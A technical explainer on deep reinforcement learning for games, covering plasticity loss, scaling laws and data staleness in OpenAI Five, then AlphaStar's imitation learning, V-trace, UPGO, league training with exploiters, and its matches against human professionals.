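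Rerun's success still does not clearly show that OpenAI Five had lost plasticity. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines plasticity loss as the difference in final error between a network already trained on earlier tasks and a fresh one, after both have trained on the last task. A fair comparison would give both networks the same amount of training on that last task, but OpenAI Five trained for about two and a half weeks on the final version of Dota 2, while Rerun trained for eight. Doubling the LSTM in August 2018 also gave OpenAI Five more than 100 million new parameters, which may have restored some of its ability to learn.

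A more direct test is possible. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, take an agent that has stopped improving and freeze the last layers of its network, h_θ. They then add two identical, randomly initialised copies of those layers, of which only the first will learn:

output = h_θ(x) + h₁(x) − h₂(x).

At first the two copies cancel out, so the agent behaves as before, just as after an exact surgery. If it then improves while an unaltered agent does not, lost plasticity probably explains why the unaltered agent stalled. In the Atari game *Phoenix*, adding the copies doubled the final score. In *Assault* it made no difference, because the agent was stuck until it started using a previously irrelevant action.

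Nobody appears to have published such a test on OpenAI Five, and a negative result would be hard to interpret. When Juliani and Ash tried the same intervention as a remedy in their PPO agents, it worked worse than doing nothing.

Newer studies also give reasons for caution. *MEAL* (2025) found loss of plasticity in teams of PPO agents over more than 10 billion steps, but notably less than earlier studies had reported over much shorter training. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, say that researchers still disagree about the causes. Their experiments link the loss to a policy that becomes too predictable, but they studied continuous actions, such as the force in a robot's joint, while OpenAI Five chose from a list of actions. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity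 Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks and found that, in the hardest noisy conditions, unstable value estimates did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity.

Unstable value estimates may also explain a problem that only Rerun had. Its reward and rating both fell as its heroes began to use Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and can then be picked up by an enemy or a teammate. When OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned, the rating kept rising.

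OpenAI Five had received the same item in November 2018 without this trouble. By then its heroes shared all their rewards, whereas Rerun's still kept part of their own. Berner and colleagues suspect that a valuable item changing hands made these individual rewards too erratic for the value function to predict. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the order in which an agent encounters parts of a game can matter, and training from scratch with everything included is not always easier.

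### Larger batches and larger networks

Full-scale runs were too expensive to repeat, so Berner and colleagues tested individual settings in runs of about a week, with a batch an eighth the size of Rerun's. They compared how many versions of the parameters each run needed to reach TrueSkill ratings of 100, 125, 150 and 175. The agent that beat OG was rated 254, far above even the highest of these, so the experiments cover only early training. Four identical runs differed by about 2 points, but the team could not afford to repeat every variation.

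The first experiment varied the batch size, the amount of play behind each update. A batch of 983,040 steps, the size Rerun used, reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times sooner than a batch of 122,880. Since each update used eight times as much data, the faster run needed

8 / 2.5 = 3.2

times as much data in total. OpenAI was therefore paying for speed. At the smaller batch size, Rerun might have taken five months instead of two.

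The advantage of large batches grew as the agents improved, which suggests that large batches may help more later in training. The team did not adjust the learning rate for each batch size, which may also have put the large batches at a disadvantage.

Work at Google DeepMind gives some support for using larger batches in longer runs. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two single-player games with different amounts of computation, C. The best batch size grew in proportion to C^0.39 in one game and C^0.26 in the other, so with ten times the computation it was about 2.5 or 1.8 times as large. They also used small runs to predict good settings for runs with ten times more computation, and these performed almost as well as the best settings they found.

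More computation can also go into a larger network. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured this trade-off in several environments, including one-on-one Dota. They trained LSTMs with between 8 and 4,096 units for 13.6 to 82.6 billion steps. Since scores in many games rise unevenly, they measured an agent's performance I by the least computation that any network in the family needs to match it. The results followed

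I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E),

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps played, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. If the network is very small, the first term dominates and more play hardly helps. If the agent has played very little, the second term dominates and a larger network hardly helps. The best use of a budget balances the two.

For one-on-one Dota, the best network size grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.76. With ten times the computation, the best network would be about 5.8 times as large but would train on only about 1.7 times as much play. On this estimate, a project that keeps adding computation should keep enlarging its network, as OpenAI did in August 2018. But Hilton and colleagues had only one run for each network size in Dota, and they warn against relying on the exact exponent. They think careful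 measurements might give about 0.5 in every field, as in language modelling. Zheng and colleagues found 0.43 and 0.44 in their two games, measuring a network's size by the computation it needs for each observation.

TrueSkill ratings in one-on-one Dota also rose predictably with computation, except at the highest levels, where they fell short of the fitted curve. Hilton and colleagues suggest that this family of networks may have a maximum rating. They also estimate very roughly that even an infinitely wide LSTM would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same level.

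Zheng and colleagues also found a smooth overall trend in Craftax, a survival game, but the best network size shrank over part of the range as computation increased. They connect this to ray interference, in which learning one part of a task holds back learning the others and causes plateaus. They doubt that every environment has a scaling law, so a smooth curve in one-on-one Dota does not guarantee one in the full game.

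### Planning further ahead

In the horizon experiment, the team started from an already skilled agent, because a beginner has no long plans to improve. This agent had trained with a discount factor of 0.9993. With 0.133 seconds between steps, its horizon was

H = T / (1 − γ) = 0.133 / 0.0007 = 190 seconds.

Berner and colleagues give a horizon of 180 seconds, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.99926. They continued training copies of the agent with different horizons and measured how often each copy beat the original. Longer horizons gave better results up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller.

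Lengthening the horizon from three minutes to twelve raises the weight of a reward ten minutes away from 3.6% of its full value to 43%. The result shows that the training method could use such distant rewards, even though each update processed play in segments of only about two seconds. It does not show that a very long horizon is necessary, since Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon of only six minutes, compared with the fourteen that OpenAI Five ended with.

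A longer horizon also makes learning noisier, since each action gets credit for more events that it did not cause. Hilton and colleagues measured the cost in a toy task, where a network names a handwritten digit at each step and immediately learns whether it was right. They then made the training method spread the credit for each answer over earlier, unrelated answers. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly as

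a + b · h,

where h is the horizon in steps, and a and b depend on the network. In Dota, unlike this task, earlier actions really do affect later rewards, so a longer horizon can be worth the cost. The toy result still gives a reason to lengthen it gradually, as OpenAI did, once the agent is skilled enough to benefit.

### Fresh data

The optimisers often learned from games played with slightly older parameters. If version N of the parameters played a segment of a game and the optimisers are now updating version M, the segment's staleness is M − N. The team expected a few minutes' delay to matter little in a run lasting months, because each update changed the parameters only slightly. They tested this by adding a queue that held data back from the optimisers.

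A staleness of about eight versions, or 256 updates, slowed learning considerably. Early in the project, the game machines sent data only after a game ended. By then the data could be hours old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful. The final system kept staleness between zero and one version.

Removing the remaining delay would have slowed training. In one experiment, the team made the machines wait for one another so that all data came from the current version of the agent. Progress per version was about the same, but the normal system reached a rating of 150 nearly three times as fast in real time.

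Reusing data also hurt learning. The team cut the number of machines playing games but left the optimisers unchanged, so each sample was used in more updates. Using each sample two or three times on average halved the speed of learning. At about six times, the agent appeared to stop improving below a rating of 75, worse than the hand-written script. Less varied data may have caused part of the harm, because fewer machines also meant fewer games at once.

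Even an average of one use per sample was not ideal, because the optimisers drew samples at random, leaving roughly 37% unused and using 26% more than once. Producing almost twice as much data as the optimisers could use reduced the repeats and gave slightly better results, but took considerably more computing. Sample reuse may also help explain Rerun's efficiency, since its average stayed between 1.0 and 1.1, while OpenAI Five's had varied between 0.8 and 2.7 as the available machines changed.

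Developers of language models now face the same trade-off. They use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, and some answers take much longer to write than others. If the learner does not wait for the slow ones, it trains on answers from older versions of the model. *Laminar* (2025) describes a training system of this kind. It defines staleness as OpenAI did, and the system usually keeps staleness below three versions. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while a model writes an answer from the delay between finishing the answer and training on it. Discarding some of the data on this basis gave better results than using all of it and kept most of the gain in speed.

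*GAC* (2026) tested training without such limits, using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question instead of learning a value function. Accuracy on reasoning problems fell at a staleness of 16, and training collapsed at 32. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a small share of the data is far older than the rest, so the average staleness can hide the most harmful data.

The damage depends on how far the policy has moved between versions, not on the number of versions alone. According to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), the largest learning rate at which training remains stable is roughly proportional to 1/S, where S is the number of updates between deliveries of new parameters. If S is eight times as large, the learning rate has to be about an eighth as large. OpenAI's eight versions and the language models' 16 or 32 are therefore not directly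 comparable.

Berner and colleagues suggested looking for methods that tolerate older data better. Such methods have had some success with language models. *GAC* proposes one that adjusts the updates to stale data. At a staleness of 16, it brought one model to 53.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh data. Competing methods were four to five points lower. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained while OpenAI Five was still learning, already included corrections for data from older policies.

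## How AlphaStar was trained: human replays, reinforcement learning and a league of opponents

OpenAI Five began with random parameters and never trained on recordings of human games. DeepMind did not expect that approach to work in StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to win with ground units. To switch to flying units, it would have to spend its resources on different buildings, produce the new units and control them well, which takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps. If it makes only part of the switch, it has a weaker army and loses more games.

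Suppose the ground strategy wins half its games against itself, a clumsy attempt at using flying units wins 30%, and a well-practised one would win 60%. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the average reward is 0 for the ground strategy, −0.4 for the clumsy attempt and +0.2 for the practised one. A policy gradient makes the clumsy attempts rarer, so the agent never gets the practice it needs. DeepMind adds that the problem reinforces itself, because reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve, and the neglected ones then look weaker than they are.

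OpenAI had faced a smaller version of this problem with Roshan, and solved it by making Roshan weaker in some training games. StarCraft has too many strategies to create a separate fix for each. DeepMind instead used human games, first to give its agents a starting point and then to keep them from abandoning human strategies. The agents then trained against one another in a league, where some had the sole task of finding weaknesses in the others.

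### The network

AlphaStar receives three kinds of input. The first is a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with the type, owner, position and health of each. The second is a map of 128 by 128 cells showing features such as terrain height and which areas are visible. The third is general information, such as the agent's resources and the time. The agent also has to move a camera around the map, and it learns little more than the owner and position of enemy units outside the camera's view.

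Each kind of input goes through a different type of network. A transformer, also used in language models, relates every unit on the list to every other. A convolutional network, designed for images, processes the map, and ordinary layers process the general facts. "Scatter connections" write the numbers describing each unit into the map at that unit's position, so the convolutional network receives each unit's details along with its location. An LSTM carries memory from one step to the next, as in OpenAI Five.

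The network could not list a probability for each of the 10²⁶ possible actions. It picks the parts of an action one after another, and each choice depends on the earlier ones:

π(a | s, z) = π(type | s, z) · π(delay | type, s, z) · … · π(target | all earlier parts, s, z).

Here s is everything the agent has observed so far, and z summarizes a human strategy. The delay is the time until the agent next looks at the game. A pointer network picks the units that will carry out the action from the list, one by one. Each pick is a choice among a few hundred units instead of among all possible groups. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) describes an improved version of the network that makes up to 64 picks.

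AlphaStar has 139 million parameters, slightly fewer than OpenAI Five, but needs only 55 million of them to play. Its value functions are used only during training.

### Learning from 971,000 replays

StarCraft II saves recordings of games, called replays, and its maker, Blizzard, has published millions of them without the players' names. DeepMind used 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500 (the top 22%). It trained one network for each race to predict the player's next action from what the player had observed.

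The training reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p:

D(p, q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ).

A replay contains one action at each point, so p is 1 for that action and 0 for all others, and the formula reduces to −log q(a), where q(a) is the probability the network gave the player's action. The divergence is 2.3 if that probability was 0.1 and 0.7 if it was 0.5.

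An average game lasts about 11 minutes, or 15,000 steps of the game's internal clock, and a player does nothing during most of them. Mathieu and colleagues kept only the steps at which the player acted, which cut the number of steps per game by a factor of twelve, and they say that AlphaStar's training did something similar. Each action includes a delay, which the network learns to predict, that gives the length of the gap before the next action.

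People follow many different plans, and the opening moves of a game often do not reveal which one a player has in mind. DeepMind therefore extracted a strategy statistic, z, from every replay. It has two parts:

- the build order, meaning the first 20 units and buildings that the player made, in sequence
- the cumulative statistics, which record the units, buildings, upgrades and effects that were present during the game

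The network received z as an extra input, so it learned to carry out a given plan. In 10% of the training examples, z was set to zero, which taught the network to play without a given plan.

DeepMind then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised its win rate against the "elite" bot, the strongest built-in opponent DeepMind tested, from 87% to 96% in games between two Protoss players. The finished imitation agents were better than about 84% of human players and could build every unit in the game.

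Mathieu and colleagues later trained agents on about 1.4 million human replays without self-play, and reached a 90% win rate against AlphaStar's imitation agent. Their best methods learned to predict the results of human games, then used the predictions to favour the better human actions. The researchers also gave the network the rating of the player it was imitating, and set this input to the highest rating when it played.

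### Rewards for following a human plan

Reinforcement learning started from the imitation networks. AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without a discount, so a win after twenty minutes counted as much as one after five. Unlike OpenAI Five, it received no rewards for resources or kills.

The agent also received extra rewards, which Vinyals and colleagues call pseudo-rewards, for following a human plan. The training system drew a z at random from the human games and rewarded the agent for staying close to it. For the build order, the system measured closeness by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. If the plan is worker, pylon, worker, gateway and the agent builds worker, pylon, gateway, the distance is 1. For the cumulative statistics, it used the Hamming distance, the number of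 entries in which two lists differ. If the plan includes stalkers and immortals but no void rays, and the agent builds only stalkers and void rays, the distance is 2.

Each kind of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25% and had its own value function. Agents also trained without a plan, free to choose their own strategy, as AlphaStar later did when it played against people. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a report on a similar StarCraft agent, notes that only AlphaStar's main agents used z.

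When a plan calls for flying units, the agent earns some reward for building them even if it loses the game. It therefore keeps practising with them long enough that it may begin to win, and its opponents get practice against them.

Training also penalised the agent for moving away from the imitation network, again measured by the KL divergence. The agent could still depart from human play when doing so won enough games to outweigh the penalty. An entropy bonus, like OpenAI Five's, encouraged it to keep trying different actions.

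In *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, which describes a small-scale reconstruction of the system, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that all this human data makes the agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. DeepMind maintains that without human data there would be almost no chance of finding successful strategies. Its own experiments support that view, since agents trained without human data were far weaker, but those runs were much shorter than AlphaStar's full training. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where many human demonstrations exist, and that someone who knows the game has to decide what z should record.

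### A forecast that uses both players' information

In self-play, the developers have access to both players' observations. DeepMind gave the value function both, while the policy received only its own side's.

Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and an agent attacks when the two armies it can see are equal, so its value function forecasts 0. In half of such games the opponent has a large hidden army and wins, and in the other half it has none and loses. The estimated advantage of attacking is then −1 or +1, depending on an army the agent could not have known about. If the value function also receives the hidden army as input, it forecasts perhaps −0.8 in the bad games and +0.8 in the good ones, and the estimates shrink to −0.2 and +0.2. They still average zero but are much less noisy, so the agent needs fewer games to learn whether attacking is a good idea. Fan and Farina later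 studied the same kind of noise in matching pennies.

The method gives the agent no hidden information in matches against people, because the value function does not take part in them.

### Correcting for older data: V-trace

The machines that played AlphaStar's training games fetched new parameters every ten seconds. Meanwhile, the learner (the machines that updated the parameters) processed about 50,000 steps a second in batches of 512 sequences. Liu and colleagues give the length of a sequence as 64 steps, which makes

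50,000 / (512 × 64) ≈ 1.5 updates a second,

or about 15 updates between one fetch and the next. The learner also stored the data and used every sequence twice. OpenAI had kept its data as fresh as possible and avoided reusing it. DeepMind accepted older data and corrected for it.

The correction, V-trace, comes from an earlier DeepMind system that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) describe in *IMPALA*. It compares how likely the current policy π and the older policy μ are to take each recorded action. If the current policy has become less likely to take an action, then whatever followed that action counts for less. With the ratio

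kₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ),

the corrected estimate of the reward still to come is

vₜ = V(sₜ) + ρₜ · ( rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ) + γ · cₜ · ( vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ₊₁) ).

ρₜ and cₜ each equal kₜ, up to an upper limit. The middle term is the surprise at this step, and the last term passes back the surprises from later steps.

For example, let both limits and γ be 1, and let there be no reward yet. The forecast is 0 before an action and 0.2 after it, and later events raise the corrected estimate for the next step to 0.6. If the two policies are equally likely to take the action, then

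v = 0 + 0.2 + (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.6.

If the current policy is only a quarter as likely to take it, then

v = 0 + 0.25 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.15.

If the current policy is three times as likely to take the action, the limit applies and v is again 0.6. Without a limit, a few unusual actions could dominate an update. Espeholt and colleagues show that a low limit on ρ makes the estimates describe a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one, while the limit on c affects only how fast and how smoothly the estimates settle.

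The policy then changes in the direction

ρₜ · ( rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ) ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

which is the ordinary policy gradient with a corrected advantage.

This works less well with StarCraft's enormous number of actions. Sending an army to one point and sending it to a neighboring point are different actions with almost the same effect, so the ratios can change a lot while the play hardly changes. The formula also multiplies a later surprise by c once for every step in between. Suppose an action has three parts, and the current policy is 0.9 times as likely as the old one to choose each part. The ratio for the whole action is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and after ten steps only 4% of a surprise is left. If the system corrects each part separately, 35% is left. DeepMind corrected the action type, the delay and the remaining parts separately, as if they were independent.

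DeepMind trained the value function without the correction, using TD(λ), a standard method that takes the recorded rewards and forecasts as they are. This biases the forecasts somewhat towards the results of older policies but makes them less noisy.

### Learning from the good part of a lost game: UPGO

DeepMind added a second update for the policy, the upgoing policy update (UPGO). To judge an action, UPGO uses the recorded results of the game for as long as the agent's later actions turn out at least as well as the value function predicted. At the first action that turns out worse, it uses the value function's prediction instead. A good decision can therefore get credit even if the agent loses the game through later mistakes.

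The update has the direction

ρₜ · ( Gₜ − V(sₜ, z) ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, z),

where ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies with an upper limit of 1, and

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, z) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁, z),

Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁, z) otherwise.

Q estimates how good a particular action is. Learning this separately for so many actions would be difficult, so AlphaStar uses the reward at that step plus the next forecast:

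Q(sₜ, aₜ, z) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁, z).

In effect, an action counts as good if the forecast does not fall after it.

Suppose the forecasts at four consecutive steps are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the agent goes on to lose. The action at the second step raised the forecast from 0.1 to 0.3, so UPGO continues past it. The action at the third step was a blunder that lowered the forecast to −0.2, so UPGO stops there and uses 0.3. The first action therefore has an advantage of

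0.3 − 0 = +0.3,

and becomes more likely. With the final result of −1 in place of G, its advantage would have been −1. The blunder itself still counts as a mistake. If the forecast keeps falling afterwards, its advantage is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5.

UPGO favors the good parts of a game, so it would credit the agent's own action even when the forecast rose because the opponent made a mistake. AlphaStar used it together with the V-trace update, which doesn't have this bias.

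### Twelve agents with different goals

These methods find a good response to a given mixture of opponents, but someone still has to choose the mixture. DeepMind had found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft agents. It compares its solution to the way people prepare for a tournament with a friend, who may play one strategy repeatedly to expose a weakness, without trying to become the best player.

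The league had twelve learning agents, four for each race: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league. All twelve started as networks trained to imitate human players, and the exploiters were sometimes reset to that starting point. In the table, PFSP stands for prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents by how often the learner beats them.

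| Agents | Opponents | When they save a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players, by PFSP; 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters, by PFSP | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or their saved copies if these are too strong | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every saved copy |
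| 6 league exploiters | All saved players, by PFSP | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a saved copy, with 25% probability |

**Main agents** had to play well against every opponent, and DeepMind chose them for the final tests against people. Their self-play included all three races, so the Protoss agent also played the current Terran and Zerg agents. The 15% share was a check on old weaknesses. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the league, shows one way to do this. The program first looks for past main exploiters that still beat the main agent in more than 70% of games. If it finds none, it looks for older main agents that the current one no longer beats reliably. If it finds neither, the agent plays ordinary self-play games.

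**Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. A newly reset exploiter is only an imitation network, so it would lose nearly every game against a strong main agent and learn very little. If its win rate was below 20%, it played half of its games against earlier copies of the main agents, favoring those at its own level. (Liu and colleagues, who worked from DeepMind's pseudocode, use a threshold of 10%.) Once an exploiter had succeeded or run out of time, the league kept a copy of it as an opponent and reset the exploiter to the imitation network, with its full range of human strategies. Without the reset, it might have kept refining one trick that the main agents had already learned to stop.

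**League exploiters** looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. No main exploiter trained against them, so it mattered less if they had weaknesses of their own. For example, a surprise attack that loses to anyone who expects it is still useful to the league if none of its players expect it.

How often the saved players formed strategy cycles depended heavily on the agents' goals. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted of main agents alone. There were fewer main agents, but at the rate they saved copies, they would have made up around a third of the league, which would explain a difference of perhaps thirty times rather than the observed 15,000. StarCraft has many cycles among specialised strategies, while the main agents mostly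 improved on their predecessors.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Drawing all saved players equally often, as in fictitious self-play, wastes many games on opponents that the learner almost always beats. PFSP gives opponent B the probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where x_B is the learner's win rate against B, the sum runs over all candidates C, and f is a weighting function. The usual choice in the league was

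f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p,

which favours the opponents that the learner loses to. Vinyals and colleagues do not state the exponent p in their main description. Both DI-engine and Liu and colleagues use p = 2 for the main agents. The alternative is

f_var(x) = x(1 − x),

which is largest at a win rate of 50% and favours evenly matched opponents. Main exploiters used it, and so did main agents that were struggling.

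If the learner's win rates x against three opponents are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the weights (1 − x)² are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The weights x(1 − x) are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50. Under either formula, dividing each weight by the sum gives that opponent's share of the games.

| Learner's win rate | Equal sampling | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
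| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

When opponents are sampled equally, the learner maximises its average win rate, so it can do well while ignoring a rare opponent that always beats it. Suppose one policy wins 95% of its games against 99 opponents but none against the hundredth, an exploiter. Another policy wins 80% against all hundred. The first policy has the higher average, 94% to 80%. But its worst result is 0%, and a human opponent who found the exploiter's strategy could use it in every game.

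The weight (1 − x)^p moves the learner's goal towards the worst case. Apart from the size of the steps, training with this weight follows

Σ (1 − xᵢ)^p · ∇xᵢ,

which is the direction that reduces

Σ (1 − xᵢ)^(p+1).

For p = 0, this is the sum of the loss rates, so the learner reduces its average loss rate. For p = 2, it is the sum of their cubes, in which one large loss rate outweighs many small ones. The policy with the weakness has a sum of 99 · 0.05³ + 1³ ≈ 1.01, and the all-round policy has 100 · 0.2³ = 0.8, so training now favours the all-round policy. As p grows, the largest loss rate increasingly dominates the sum, until the learner prepares only for the opponent it loses to most often.

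The shares of the games show the same thing. If a main agent wins 90% of its games against 99 opponents and none against an exploiter, equal sampling gives the exploiter 1% of the games. With squared weights, the exploiter gets

1 / (99 · 0.01 + 1) ≈ 50%.

A single successful exploiter can therefore take up half of a main agent's PFSP games until the main agent learns to deal with it.

AlphaStar's league used prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents based on the learner's current win rate against each one. Separate machines continually played extra games to keep these win rates up to date, so an old opponent became more likely to be chosen soon after the learner started losing to it again. In OpenAI Five's training, this might have taken weeks.

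### The league as a case of a more general method

The league resembles Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method that Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In PSRO, each player has a growing set of policies. One round has four steps:

1. The policies play one another, and the average results go into a payoff table.
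2. A rule, the meta-strategy solver, uses the table to give each policy a probability.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
4. The new policy joins the set.

The choice of probabilities in the second step produces several older methods.

| Opponent probabilities | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All on the opponent's current, still-learning policy | Ordinary simultaneous learning, as in plain self-play |
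| All on the latest saved policy | Repeated best response, which goes round in circles in rock-paper-scissors |
| Equal for all saved policies | Fictitious play |
| A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | The double oracle method |

The double oracle method solves rock-paper-scissors quickly. If both players begin with rock, the best response is paper. In a table with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is for both players to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors. The table then contains all three moves, and its equilibrium is to play each with equal probability. Fictitious play only approaches that mixture gradually. In any finite two-player game, the double oracle method eventually reaches an equilibrium, though it may have to add every strategy first, as it does here.

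Lanctot and colleagues argue that fictitious play ignores how good the saved policies are. They also argue that a best response to an equilibrium has learned only about situations that the equilibrium strategies lead to, and may play badly elsewhere. As a compromise, they gave every saved policy at least a small probability of being chosen as an opponent.

In these terms, PFSP is a meta-strategy solver that uses only the learner's own win rates and never computes an equilibrium. Vinyals and colleagues think the league differs from PSRO mainly in giving its agents separate goals. The league also avoids a problem that Lanctot and colleagues describe, in which each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. Main agents are never reset, and exploiters can already play like a fairly good human after a reset. The double oracle method's guarantee assumes exact best responses, but a StarCraft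 agent trained for a few billion steps only roughly approximates one, and nobody has proved that the league converges.

PSRO normally ends with a mixture of policies, and an early version of AlphaStar did too. In the league that DeepMind (2019) described that January, new competitors branched off from existing ones, and the agents that played professionals came from a Nash equilibrium of the league. The final system instead played with a single network for each race. Researchers are still developing PSRO. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) tries to reduce the amount of play it requires, and in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) language models write the policies as program code.

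### Scale

Each of the twelve agents had its own training system, which ran 16,000 games at once on about 4,200 processor cores. It also used 32 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks. Half of the TPUs computed the actions in the games, and the other half updated the agent's parameters. The whole league used 384 TPUs and played 192,000 games at a time. A central coordinator kept the payoff table, arranged the matches and reset the exploiters. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

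The rules for saving copies depend on this scale. At 50,000 steps a second, a period of 2 billion steps takes about 11 hours, so even an unsuccessful league exploiter added a new opponent roughly twice a day. *TStarBot-X* tried to keep the same number of steps with less hardware, and one period took more than ten days. At that speed, an exploiter would have completed only about four periods in 44 days.

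## AlphaStar's results against people and in controlled experiments

A preliminary version of AlphaStar played two professionals in December 2018, and the final version played anonymously on StarCraft II's online ladder in the summer of 2019.

### Ten wins and a loss

On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar won all five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who normally plays Zerg. The preliminary agent could only play Protoss against Protoss on one map, so TLO had to play Protoss too. He prepared with about a hundred games. He estimated that his Protoss play was "not pro level" but probably still in the top percentile (Synced, 2019).

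A week later, after more training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. This result was more meaningful because MaNa ranked higher than TLO and specialised in Protoss. DeepMind kept both matches secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, according to a timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

MaNa then played one more game, live, against a new prototype. Unlike the earlier agents, which saw everything their units could see across the whole map at once, the prototype had to look at one part of the map at a time, as people do. It built a large army of stalkers, but MaNa scouted carefully and beat it with immortals. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a news post on a StarCraft site, puts the prototype's estimated rating at over 7,000 MMR. That is higher than any overall rating the final agents later earned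 on the ladder, so the estimate was a poor guide to play against people.

One reader of the post objected to its headline and suggested 10–0 for the agents with the full view and 0–1 for the agent with the camera. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* also stresses that AlphaStar lost once it had to play without one of its superhuman advantages. A single game cannot show that the camera made the difference, especially since the camera prototype was a different agent and MaNa already had five games of experience. A later experiment by Vinyals and colleagues is better evidence that the camera hurts performance. An imitation agent with a camera won 87% of its games against the built-in elite bot, while one without won 96%.

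### The dispute about speed

Critics also objected to how AlphaStar controlled its units. A person has to move a mouse and click, but AlphaStar sent its commands directly to the game and never missed. The preliminary version could take only a limited number of actions in each five-second window, but it could save them for a fight and use them in a burst no person could match. These advantages made its wins weak evidence of good strategy.

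For the final version, DeepMind worked out new conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees. AlphaStar now used a camera, and each camera movement counted as an action. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. DeepMind explains that one action can combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. By the game's count, the limit is as high as 792 a minute.

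AlphaStar could also be slow to notice surprises. It decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average after 370 milliseconds, and then needed about 110 milliseconds to act. If something unexpected happened halfway through an average wait, AlphaStar would respond after

185 + 110 = 295 milliseconds.

OpenAI Five took 217 milliseconds on average.

The table compares AlphaStar with human players on the ladder. Action rates are given in "effective" actions per minute, which leave out most redundant clicks. The peak is the rate that a player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

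| Race | AlphaStar, average | People, average | AlphaStar, peak | People, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

Excluding redundant actions, AlphaStar acted slightly more often than people on average, but people had much higher peak rates. Some of these peaks probably come from holding down a key to repeat a command, so they overstate how fast a person can make decisions. Vinyals and colleagues found that people acted more often than AlphaStar on average when redundant actions were included. About a third of the human actions were redundant, compared with 9% to 19% of AlphaStar's.

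DeepMind also trained agents under different limits, in the shortened experiments described below.

| Limit, compared with AlphaStar's | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 200% | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1,145 | 1,419 | 1,536 | 1,540 | 1,411 | 1,392 |

An agent with half the usual action limit was practically as strong, and agents that could act faster were weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have learned precise unit control instead of varied strategies. This is good evidence that AlphaStar did not need superhuman speed. It does not show whether AlphaStar needed superhuman precision, because even the slowest of these agents clicked without aiming error.

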